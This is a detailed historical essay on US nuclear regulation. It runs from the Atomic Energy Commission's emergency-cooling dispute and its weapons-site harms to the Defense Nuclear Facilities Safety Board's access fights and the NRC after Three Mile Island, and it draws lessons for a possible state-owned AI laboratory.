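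The tests proved that the programs could be badly wrong, and manufacturers had used such programs to help design the emergency systems of real reactors. The tests did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor. Its core was nine inches long, while a real one was twelve feet. It also had only one loop of pipe carrying water to and from the core, while a commercial reactor had two to four, so more of the emergency water was likely to miss the model's core and run out through the break. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that emergency water would reach a real core, but said that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

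Researchers at Oak Ridge also found problems when they overheated fuel rods. The rods could swell by more than 100 percent, which might block the channels between them. Industry tests had suggested swelling of no more than 60 percent. The manufacturers also held that cladding would survive at up to 2,700°F, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F. Brittle rods could shatter and collapse into a heap that water could not flow through.

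Price asked a task force of his regulatory staff, led by the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer, to review the problem, and wanted no public discussion until it reported. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" after he learned that the researchers had taken the Semiscale model apart to build a better one, that there was no money to reassemble the old one, and that most of the people doing related work were about to lose their jobs.

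The AEC did not tell even the Joint Committee about the results until two committee members heard of them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. Seaborg then asked the budget office to restore money for safety research and got $2 million. One of his senior managers thought the AEC needed $30 million or $40 million.

### The interim criteria

In June 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished its report, the commissioners issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. A company had to show by calculation that if its reactor lost its cooling water, the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and cool before it became brittle. No more than 1 percent of the cladding could react with water or steam, a reaction that gives off heat and explosive hydrogen. The company also had to assume, as the Semiscale tests suggested, that emergency water injected while the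 reactor was still losing pressure would be wasted.

Primack and von Hippel point out that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet these criteria, though some needed concessions. The AEC gave the oldest reactors until July 1974 to improve their emergency systems. It expected a few new ones to reduce their power, by 7 or 8 percent at Turkey Point in Florida and by 2 percent at Indian Point 2, near New York. The industry disliked even these cuts, and Shaw thought the criteria too strict. The advisory committee accepted the criteria only as a stopgap.

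Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons, and that it could otherwise have waited for more tests. More than fifty reactor applications were under review, and several parts of the country were short of electricity. The AEC's licensing board members were about to meet, and the commissioners wanted to reassure them. The Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays. President Nixon had also just made the breeder central to his energy policy, and White House officials worried that the dispute would damage it.

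That same month the AEC stopped paying for the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after a loss of cooling water. The AEC was short of money, but these experiments could have shown whether 2,300°F was a safe limit. The limit was not obviously safe, because cladding can become brittle at lower temperatures if it stays hot long enough.

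### How outsiders forced a hearing

In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economist at Harvard, came across an official notice giving the public thirty days to request a hearing on the licence for the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, and they filed a request hours before the deadline. A Chicago group opposing other reactors told them about the failed Idaho tests. In July the Union published a report on what a failure of emergency cooling could do, and two television networks covered it the same evening.

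The licensing system gave these critics a right to be heard. In November Ford questioned witnesses at the hearing on Indian Point 2, and in December the licensing board told the AEC it had serious doubts about the interim criteria. The AEC did not want to have the same argument at every plant, so it arranged a single national hearing on the criteria, which began in January 1972.

The AEC tried to limit what critics could use at the rule-making hearing. Unlike in local hearings, they could not compel witnesses to appear or the AEC to produce documents. The AEC also refused to release the advisory committee's review of the criteria, and the committee did not take part in the hearing. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC that the committee should advise the public only through written reports on which its members agreed, a practice that hid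 their disagreements. Hanauer later admitted under questioning that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the criteria.

The critics still got much of the information they needed. The government had kept civilian reactor research unclassified for years, so Ford could collect technical reports from Oak Ridge and AEC headquarters. He and Henry Kendall, a physicist in the group, also visited the laboratories and found that many researchers shared their doubts. The critics' lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue for the AEC's internal memoranda under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. The commissioners then overruled their own hearing board and released most of the memoranda. The critics also received other documents by post in unmarked envelopes.

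Outsiders had these openings because private companies owned the reactors and needed licences, and because the research was not secret. They would have neither opening with a state laboratory that did classified work and needed no licence, unless the law that created the laboratory provided for them.

### What the hearings exposed

One of the released memoranda was dated 1 June 1971, a few weeks before the AEC issued the interim criteria. It was written by Morris Rosen, who headed the regulatory staff's branch for studying how safety systems performed, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. They objected to relying on computer programs, and wrote that the performance of the emergency systems "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing". At the hearing Colmar called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then the AEC had removed Rosen from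 his post and made him an adviser, and Colmar had asked for a transfer. Rosen said he had to consider the move a promotion, though he no longer worked on emergency cooling. He later left the AEC.

When Cherry asked whether any members of Hanauer's own task force could not personally support the official testimony, Norman Lauben raised his hand. He said that if one of the values in the computer programs was 20 percent too high, an emergency system that met the criteria might still fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that an error of that size was within the uncertainty of the measurements. Hanauer disagreed with Lauben's conclusion but conceded that Lauben understood this part of the problem better than he did.

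Philip Rittenhouse, whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had cancelled, testified that many of his colleagues shared his doubts. When asked to prove it, he read out 28 names from the AEC's laboratories and headquarters. The list rested on his own account of private conversations, but Cottrell, who was on it, had already written to the AEC in December 1971 that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors asked for the letter back, claiming that it was only a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not.

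Curtis Haire managed the nuclear safety research that Aerojet Nuclear ran in Idaho for the AEC. He testified that Shaw's office reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication, and that Aerojet had to cut nearly all discussion of what the Semiscale failures meant for real emergency systems. Shaw accepted Cherry's description of this as censoring, and defended it by saying that reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire said the editing had little to do with technical disagreement. He believed Shaw's division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public, and said Shaw's deputy for reactor safety had told him so.

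Haire later lost his job and got another, running "program development". Officials denied that this was a punishment. But Aerojet's president had warned that he could not guarantee the job of anyone whose testimony might "sour his relationship with the customer", meaning the AEC. Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, protected people Shaw disliked by moving them to parts of the laboratory Shaw did not control. Idaho National Laboratory recounts that some of its researchers would meet Gillette, the *Science* reporter, only in secret, at night on a back street in Idaho Falls.

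Schlesinger, by then the AEC's chairman, asked Weinberg to tell his staff to give their views "fully and without reservation". Weinberg complained in his reply that the AEC had not properly involved the laboratories when it wrote the criteria. Carrigan argues for keeping two jobs in one agency because the two sides can share knowledge. The AEC included builders, researchers and regulators, but its regulators set a temperature limit without making full use of the people who had tested the metal.

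### The AEC's defence and the final criteria

The AEC had a serious technical case. A sudden break in a large pipe was very unlikely, and emergency cooling was only one of several layers of protection. The AEC's regulators had told companies to assume the worst in their calculations: a complete break in a large pipe, no useful emergency water while the reactor lost pressure, and every fuel rod as hot as the hottest one. Some other tests had agreed with the predictions. The regulators expected to settle the remaining questions before most of the plants under construction were ready to run.

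In autumn 1972, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the emergency cooling dispute, which the national hearing had not yet settled, and go ahead with licensing seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to keep the subject out of local hearings.

In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, Schlesinger's successor, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw and gave it to a former chairman of the advisory committee. Shaw resigned within weeks. Senator Howard Baker had proposed such a change a year earlier, but Schlesinger and senior members of the Joint Committee had supported Shaw. Ray made the change while the AEC's dual mandate was still in place, which suggests that a determined chairman could have made it years earlier.

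The commissioners issued the final criteria on 28 December 1973. Most of the manufacturers had asked for weaker rules than the interim ones, while Ford and Kendall had argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all. The commissioners largely adopted their own staff's proposal, which was slightly stricter than the interim criteria and filled some of the gaps the hearing had exposed. The staff thought some reactors might have to cut their power by as much as 20 percent until they improved their emergency systems, but Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic".

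Meanwhile, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and other petitioners had asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, saying that "we do not live in a risk-less society" and that the law required only reasonable assurance of safety. It added that none of the experts the petitioners relied on supported such an extraordinary step. However, Colmar had testified that reactors should run at lower power until more test results were available.

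In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal. Judge Robinson (1975), in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reasoned that if an agency had to close plants whenever a witness criticised its rules, it could not hold a hearing on better ones without risking the closure of every plant. The petitioners had also not taken part in the proceedings that produced the criteria. The court considered only whether the AEC's decision was arbitrary or unlawful, so its ruling is weak evidence that the emergency systems would have worked.

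### What the full-system tests found

Better evidence came from LOFT. Its first test with a nuclear core took place on 9 December 1978, ten years later than planned and nearly four years after the AEC closed. Engineers simulated a complete break in one of the main pipes. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that the cladding reached 789 kelvin, or about 960°F. In a second test, at higher power, it reached about 1,185°F. Both temperatures were far below the interim limit of 2,300°F.

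The computer programs had been wrong again, this time by being too pessimistic. They had not predicted that water still in the reactor's pipes would surge back through the core and cool the rods about eight seconds after the break, before the emergency system injected any water. In June 1982 engineers ran a harsher test designed to prevent this early cooling. The cladding reached 1,479°F, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The emergency system covered the core with water again, and the engineers detected no core damage.

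*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) found that only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core in LOFT, whereas almost all of it did in the Semiscale tests. The emergency system worked even when engineers deliberately weakened it. LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor, and the temperature sensors on its fuel rods lowered the early temperature peak somewhat. But Leach and Linebarger found a close match when they used the same computer model to simulate a full-size plant, and further experiments confirmed that the early cooling was real.

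So the AEC was probably right that reactors could keep running while research continued. But in 1971 it could not have known how large the safety margin was, because it had put off the experiments that would measure it. Cancelling the Oak Ridge work and editing the Idaho reports made that margin harder to determine. An agency that handled later bad news the same way could not count on being as lucky.

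The AEC had based its criteria on the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1979, after a much smaller leak led to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the LOFT engineers turned to studying small leaks, which their computer programs predicted less well.

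## Bomb tests, uranium mines and weapons plants under government ownership

The AEC's own bomb tests and weapons plants needed no outside licence, unlike the private reactors in the cooling dispute. The agency set the production targets, wrote the safety rules, judged whether its sites met them and decided what the public could know. These sites are the closest precedent for a state-owned AI laboratory.

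### Company staff in government plants

The AEC owned its factories but hired companies to run them, as the wartime Manhattan Project had done. According to Walker, the AEC employed about 6,700 people in 1952, and its contractors employed about 135,000. General Electric made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats, near Denver, where workers shaped plutonium into bomb cores.

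It was hard for the AEC to inspect its contractors with detachment, because it also set their production targets and missed its own goals if it stopped a plant for safety. The contractors had little to fear from a mistake, because the AEC reimbursed their costs and the government agreed to cover damages from a nuclear accident. Mazuzan and Walker describe how the 1946 Act created a class of secrets called "restricted data" and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. Because of this secrecy, a state health inspector could see little inside a weapons plant unless the AEC allowed it.

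### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded about 100 bombs in the open air at its Nevada Test Site, north-west of Las Vegas. It preferred to test when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and California, which often sent the fallout over small towns in Nevada and southern Utah. On 19 May 1953 a 32-kiloton test called Harry dropped heavy fallout on St George, Utah. Officials told residents over the radio to stay indoors, but some heard the warning only after the fallout had arrived.

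About 4,400 sheep died in the region that spring. The AEC blamed poor feeding and bad weather, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case, Sherman Christensen, concluded that government lawyers and officials had deceived him by withholding evidence that pointed to radiation. An appeals court overturned that finding, and the cause of the deaths is still in dispute.

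AEC pamphlets told people near the Nevada test site that their best course was not to worry about fallout. At a 1955 meeting, Commissioner Thomas Murray told colleagues that nothing must interfere with the current series of tests. In 1965 Edward Weiss, of the US Public Health Service, counted 28 leukaemia deaths in south-western Utah where he expected 19. A senior AEC manager, Dwight Ink, warned that publishing such studies could bring bad publicity, lawsuits and trouble for the Nevada programme. Weiss's study did not become public until 1979.

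Later research weakly supports some of the fears about leukaemia. In 1990 a University of Utah team found that people in the highest dose group were about 1.7 times as likely to have died of leukaemia as those in the lowest, though the difference could have been due to chance. The link was clearer among people who had been young at the time of the tests.

The larger harm probably came through milk. Cows ate grass dusted with radioactive iodine, people drank the milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroid glands. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the average American had received a thyroid dose of about 2 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) from the Nevada tests. Young children received several times as much, because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids. The institute's scientists estimated about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed,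 with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Most thyroid cancers are curable. The AEC gave photographic companies fallout forecasts so they could protect their film, but it did not warn dairy farmers.

### Radon in the uranium mines

Private companies owned most American uranium mines, but for about two decades the Atomic Energy Commission was almost their only customer. Uranium ore gives off radon, which decays into radioactive particles that can cause lung cancer when miners breathe them in. Doctors had linked uranium-bearing mines in central Europe to lung cancer before the Second World War. Blowing fresh air through the tunnels was a well-known and fairly cheap remedy.

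The Public Health Service began studying American miners in 1950. To get into the mines, its doctors agreed not to alarm the men about the danger. The AEC said it had no power to order ventilation, because the law gave it authority over uranium only after the ore had left the ground. That was a plausible reading of the statute, but as the buyer, the AEC could have written health requirements into its contracts, as it already had with private suppliers of beryllium, a toxic metal used in weapons. Merril Eisenbud, who ran a health laboratory for the AEC in New York, later recalled that headquarters rejected his office's proposal to do the same for uranium.

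Health officials measured the radon hazard in "working levels". One working level is a concentration of radon's decay products that will release 130,000 million electronvolts of alpha radiation per litre of air. A miner who breathes it for 170 hours, about a month's work, accumulates one working-level month of exposure. Some mines in the 1950s had ten working levels or more. A man who worked for a year at ten working levels accumulated 120 working-level months, thirty times the yearly limit that the government eventually adopted.

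The agencies argued over that limit in 1967. The Federal Radiation Council, on which the AEC sat with other departments, had discussed radon at length without setting a standard. In May the Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, lost patience and announced a limit of 0.3 working levels, or 3.6 working-level months a year, for mines that sold to the government. The AEC objected that the evidence did not justify such a strict limit and that many mines could not meet it. The council then recommended 12 working-level months a year. The government accepted that figure at first, then reduced it to four in 1971, just after the AEC stopped buying uranium.

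By 1990, 371 of the 3,238 white miners in the Public Health Service's study had died of lung cancer, against about 64 expected. Among 757 Navajo miners, 34 had died of it, against about 10 expected. Many of the white miners smoked, which added to their risk, but few of the Navajo miners smoked heavily.

The AEC was not solely to blame for these deaths, since the mining companies and the states could also have ordered ventilation, and the AEC bought the ore but did not own the mines. But it had a direct interest in cheap and plentiful ore, and it resisted the strict limit, which was set by the head of a department that made no weapons.

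### Contamination at Rocky Flats and Hanford

A fire in the plutonium buildings at Rocky Flats in May 1969 caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Independent scientists then tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium, much of which had leaked from drums of waste oil and blown off the site. The Atomic Energy Commission had not told the plant's neighbours about the drums. A study for Colorado's health department later concluded that the neighbours' added risk of cancer was small.

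The Department of Energy took over the weapons plants in 1977. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats, which they had entered by offering the managers a briefing on a terrorist threat. Rockwell International, by then the plant's operator, sued the government in September, arguing that it could not carry out its contract without breaking the law on hazardous waste. In March 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten crimes, including illegally storing waste and polluting local creeks, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors could not prove some of the more serious allegations, such as secret burning of waste at night. They charged no department officials, although members of the grand jury wanted to.

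Neighbouring landowners sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, and the government bore the cost because it had promised to cover its contractors. Taxpayers also paid about $7 billion to clean up the site.

Hanford released about 730,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1957, most of it by the end of 1945. Scientists who later reconstructed the doses estimated that a child on a nearby farm who drank milk from the family's cow could have received between 54 and 870 rads to the thyroid. In December 1949 the AEC and the Air Force deliberately released about 8,000 curies there to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium production. The public learned of this test, the Green Run, in 1986, when the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of records under pressure from local residents and journalists.

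The largest study of the health effects found less harm than many residents expected. Researchers examined 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children and whose estimated thyroid doses averaged about 17 rads. Thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher doses than among those with lower ones. The dose estimates were uncertain, so the study could have missed a small effect.

The Hanford plant left 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, about a third of which have probably leaked. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. A private company with that liability would have gone bankrupt, but the weapons programme kept its budget and left later taxpayers to pay for the clean-up.

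### How the law protected the owner

Nearly 1,200 people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, or their relatives, sued in *Allen v. United States*. Congress had consented in 1946 to lawsuits over negligence by federal employees, but it made an exception for decisions that the law leaves to officials' discretion, even when officials abuse that discretion. The exception is meant to stop courts from second-guessing policy through damages claims.

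Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 sample cases. In 1984 he ruled that the decision to test bombs was a matter of policy, but that warning people and measuring their exposure were part of carrying it out, so the exception did not cover them. He found the government negligent and awarded damages in ten of the cases. An appeals court reversed him in 1987, holding that the AEC had also used discretion in deciding how much to warn and monitor, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific binding duty that officials broke. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result, but wrote that many people would be surprised to learn that the king could still do no wrong. Navajo miners lost a similar case, *Begay v. United States*, for the same reason.

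The exception discourages a state owner from writing strict rules for itself. If an agency orders its staff to warn everyone within 200 miles of a test, people they fail to warn can sue, but they probably cannot if the agency leaves warnings to the judgement of the officer in charge.

Congress compensated some of the victims instead. Under a 1990 law, it apologised and offered $50,000 to downwind residents with certain cancers and $100,000 to uranium miners with certain lung diseases. The programme had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 people by June 2024, when it lapsed. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the payment for downwind residents to $100,000. The first payments came roughly forty years after the tests began, too late to influence the officials who had run the tests.

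State governments met a related obstacle when they tried to enforce pollution laws. Ohio sued the Department of Energy over Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati that had broken laws on water pollution and hazardous waste. In April 1992, the Supreme Court held in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's sovereign immunity from fines that punish past violations. A court could still order an agency to comply and fine it for disobeying, but the agency would owe no fine for violations before the order.

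Congress responded in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states and the Environmental Protection Agency fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law. For waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, the Act delayed fines for three years while the department planned how to treat it. Federal sites remained immune from fines under the water-pollution law. Laws that regulate AI developers would likewise need to waive immunity explicitly before anyone could fine a state laboratory for breaking them.

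### The defence of the AEC

The AEC's defenders point first to the emergency it worked under. Hanford released most of its iodine while the country was at war and racing to build a bomb. Its scientists then cut yearly releases by more than 90% between 1945 and 1947 by letting the fuel cool longer before processing it. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, American leaders had serious reason to believe that falling behind in weapons could kill far more people than fallout would. Urgency is a weaker excuse for the resistance to radon limits in 1967, and it hardly applies to the waste at Rocky Flats in the 1980s.

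The science was also less certain then. In the early 1950s many experts believed that radiation did no harm below some threshold dose, and few were studying iodine in milk. British officials banned milk from about 200 square miles around the Windscale plutonium plant after a fire there in October 1957, but most of the Nevada fallout had come down by then. This uncertainty excuses the AEC more for fallout than for radon, because the European evidence on miners was already old. The AEC was also partly responsible for the uncertainty, since it classified data that outside scientists could have used to test its assurances.

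Private industry did comparable harm. In the early 1930s a contractor for Union Carbide dug a tunnel through nearly pure silica at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, and gave most of the workers no protection from the dust. The physician Martin Cherniack later estimated that at least 764 of them died. Asbestos companies concealed the dangers of their product for decades and killed far more people than the weapons plants did. Private ownership therefore did not guarantee care, and a private bomb industry might have been as secretive as the AEC. But the victims of asbestos could sue, and their lawsuits drove the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, into bankruptcy in 1982. The threat of lawsuits came too late for many workers, but it gave other companies a reason to change that the AEC never had.

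### A safety board that could only advise

By the late 1980s the Department of Energy's credibility was poor enough that Congress wanted an outside check on the weapons plants. Greg Sosson, a senior official at the department, writes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson 2026) that Congress created the Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The Board should have five expert members. It advises the Secretary of Energy, whom the U.S. Code describes as both "operator and regulator" of the plants, in both roles.

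The Board can inspect plants, investigate accidents, require reports from the Secretary and make formal recommendations. The Secretary must answer each recommendation publicly but may reject it. If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat, it also informs the President. It cannot fine anyone, issue a licence or close a plant. A separate regulator would be a much stronger check.

The Board's advice did change some practices. In 1994 it warned about plutonium stored in unsuitable containers at plants that had stopped production, and the department began a long programme to stabilise it. A 1995 recommendation led the department to adopt a common system for planning hazardous work at all its sites. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose the public to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department strengthened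 the building and reduced the amount of material at risk.

Other advice had less effect. In 2012 the Board asked the department to decontaminate a building at Savannah River where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times the yearly limit. The problem remained unresolved six years later, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). The department also rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at the same site.

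In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the Board's access to sites and documents. Scientific American's *White House Hobbles Nuclear Weapons Safety Agency* describes the administration as working in open partnership with the contractors who ran the plants. Congress sided with the Board, changing its legal right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and limiting the Secretary's grounds for refusing it.

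The Board then lost its three-member quorum when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers left that October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member. Without a quorum, the chair may exercise some of the Board's powers for a limited time. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year the Board would be able to give only informal advice. The Board still had no quorum when that year ended in January 2026.

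Access worsened soon afterwards. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. On 10 March 2026 Sosson and another official, James McConnell, instructed the managers of the weapons sites to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority before answering it. They argued that the department, as "owner and operator", must keep all decision-making power, and said some sites had complained that the Board's staff were overreaching. They also told managers not to share drafts of new safety rules.

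The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) disputed this in a letter to the Secretary in April. By law the Board gets the access it considers necessary, and the Secretary may refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access. The dispute over drafts is about how to read an amendment that Congress passed after the 2018 order. The amendment forbids the Board to publish the department's internal deliberations, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to see them. McConnell and Sosson also noted that the Board has no role in the safety of atomic weapons themselves. They left out the next sentence of the statute, which entitles the Board to any information about weapons it needs for its other work. The Board's reading fits the text better, but the Board has no power to enforce it.

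In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it had been explicitly denied access eight times in six months, and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It had been unable to finish reviewing the electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy had also withheld the schedule of experiments at the Nevada site and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex.

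On 13 August the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. It said the changes replaced box-ticking with accountability for results. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in November, two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked the department's inspector general whether contractors had helped write the changes and what evidence showed they were safe. Nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee of the state's legislature unanimously warned of an "urgent threat" to workers and communities. In August the department also unilaterally remade the citizens' board that advises it on Hanford, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick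 who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026).

The administration has not tried to abolish the safety board. It asked Congress for $45 million for the Board for fiscal 2026 and again for 2027, more than the $42 million Congress provided for 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB*, 2026). When Summers left, he saw strong signs that the administration supported the Board. It is too early to say whether the looser directives will cause accidents. But funding inspectors does little good if the department can decide what they see, and the department was restricting their access just as it increased weapons production. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in November.

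## The split of the Atomic Energy Commission and the record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In 1974 Congress gave civilian power reactors a separate regulator, though it never did so for the weapons plants. By then supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate reactors.

The critics no longer trusted the AEC, and the cooling hearings had given them new reasons not to. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, describes a lawsuit that six environmental groups filed in January 1972. The groups argued that the dual mandate was unconstitutional because nobody could get a fair licensing hearing from an agency with a duty to promote reactors. The court dismissed the case in 1975 without ruling on that question because Congress had already abolished the AEC.

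The AEC was also split up because of oil. In June 1973 President Nixon asked Congress for a single agency to research every kind of energy, and in October Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. The AEC's laboratories were the obvious core for such an agency, but an agency that also worked on coal and solar power had no particular reason to license reactors. Senator Abraham Ribicoff praised the bill for creating the organisations needed to end dependence on foreign oil. Gross noticed that the oil shortage would also put pressure on the new regulator to license plants faster.

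### What each agency received

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took the laboratories, research programmes, weapons plants and 6,320 of the AEC's employees. The NRC took licensing and inspection, with 1,970 employees. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

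The Act corrected several of the AEC's faults. The NRC got its own research office, so its staff no longer depended on a reactor developer like Milton Shaw for safety tests, although ERDA still owned the laboratories that did much of the work. Companies had to report safety defects or risk a fine. The NRC had to report serious incidents to Congress every quarter and tell the public about each one within 15 days.

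The NRC also gained authority over some of the government's own reactors. ERDA needed a licence for any new reactor that would supply a power company or demonstrate that a design was fit for commercial use, but not for pure research reactors.

Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. All five AEC commissioners were Republicans when Congress passed the Act. The president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as was already true at the AEC. Gross doubted that the Act changed enough, because companies would still settle the staff's objections in private before any public hearing.

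Congress also abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among several committees. After that, no single committee both championed nuclear power and controlled its regulator.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactivity, and people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than a chest X-ray.

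President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, was "unable to fulfill its responsibility for providing an acceptable level of safety". It saw traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in the NRC's decisions, and thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience first. John Ahearne, an NRC commissioner who had joined only in 1978 and had never worked at the AEC, told the inquiry that the agency was still basically geared to nurturing a growing industry.

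The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so no damage followed. An engineer at the manufacturer and an inspector at the NRC both saw the danger, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. Their training met NRC standards that the inquiry called "shallow", according to TIME's *Energy*. The NRC proposed to fine Three Mile Island's owner $155,000, the most the law then allowed.

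The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at any time, which would have made the agency less independent of the president. It thought that sharing control among five people had left nobody clearly in charge. Carter kept the five-member commission but replaced its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, and gave the chairman's office more power.

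### Why old habits outlasted the AEC

Almost all the regulatory staff had moved from the AEC to the NRC. William Anders, the NRC's first chairman, had been an AEC commissioner, and another of the first five commissioners had been the AEC's general counsel. Few places outside the AEC and the nuclear industry employed people who understood reactors. TIME's *Does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulate enough?* cites a 1975 study that found 65 percent of the staff had worked for companies with NRC licences, permits or contracts.

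Hendrie told TIME that he had never worked for the commercial nuclear industry, but he had been a senior safety official at the AEC. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force on emergency cooling, suggested that the AEC stop approving a type of small containment building that many reactors used. Hendrie found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". Five years later he was running the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power.

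The NRC also inherited about 55 licensed reactors and the assumptions behind their licences. The AEC had taught its staff to think of accidents as sudden breaks in large pipes. Challenging that assumption meant questioning dozens of finished plants, which would have been awkward for any regulator, whatever its mandate.

The NRC sometimes acted in ways the AEC had not. In January 1979 it publicly withdrew its support for the summary of a large study, begun under the AEC, that had made reactor accidents look very unlikely. The AEC, by contrast, had hidden its own alarming accident estimates. In March, shortly before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC shut five eastern plants because of an error in the computer program used to design their pipes to withstand earthquakes, although the engineering firm's chairman insisted that the pipes would hold. By 1979 the NRC was more willing than the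 AEC had been to make companies pay for safety, but it was still focused on the wrong kind of accident.

### How much safer reactors became, and why

After the accident, the NRC required better control rooms, training and emergency plans, and stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. Only 22 of a proposed 70 inspectors had been on duty that spring, according to TIME. Senator Gary Hart worried that inspectors who lived beside a plant would come to share its owner's interests. The NRC tries to prevent this by limiting how long an inspector may stay at one site.

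Reactors then became much more reliable. In the table, a person-rem is a unit for adding up the radiation doses of all the workers at a plant.

| Average per US reactor | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' yearly dose (person-rem) | 790 | 330 | 120 | 80 |
| Output as a share of the maximum | 56% | 66% | 88% | 91% |

The dose for 1980 was unusually high because workers were modifying plants after the accident. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. No American power reactor has melted its fuel since 1979, a period of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Applying the method the AEC's consultants used in 1965 to this record gives 95 percent confidence that the chance of a meltdown is below about one in 1,500 per reactor-year. The record is too short to confirm that reactors meet the NRC's goal of one in 10,000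 for serious core damage.

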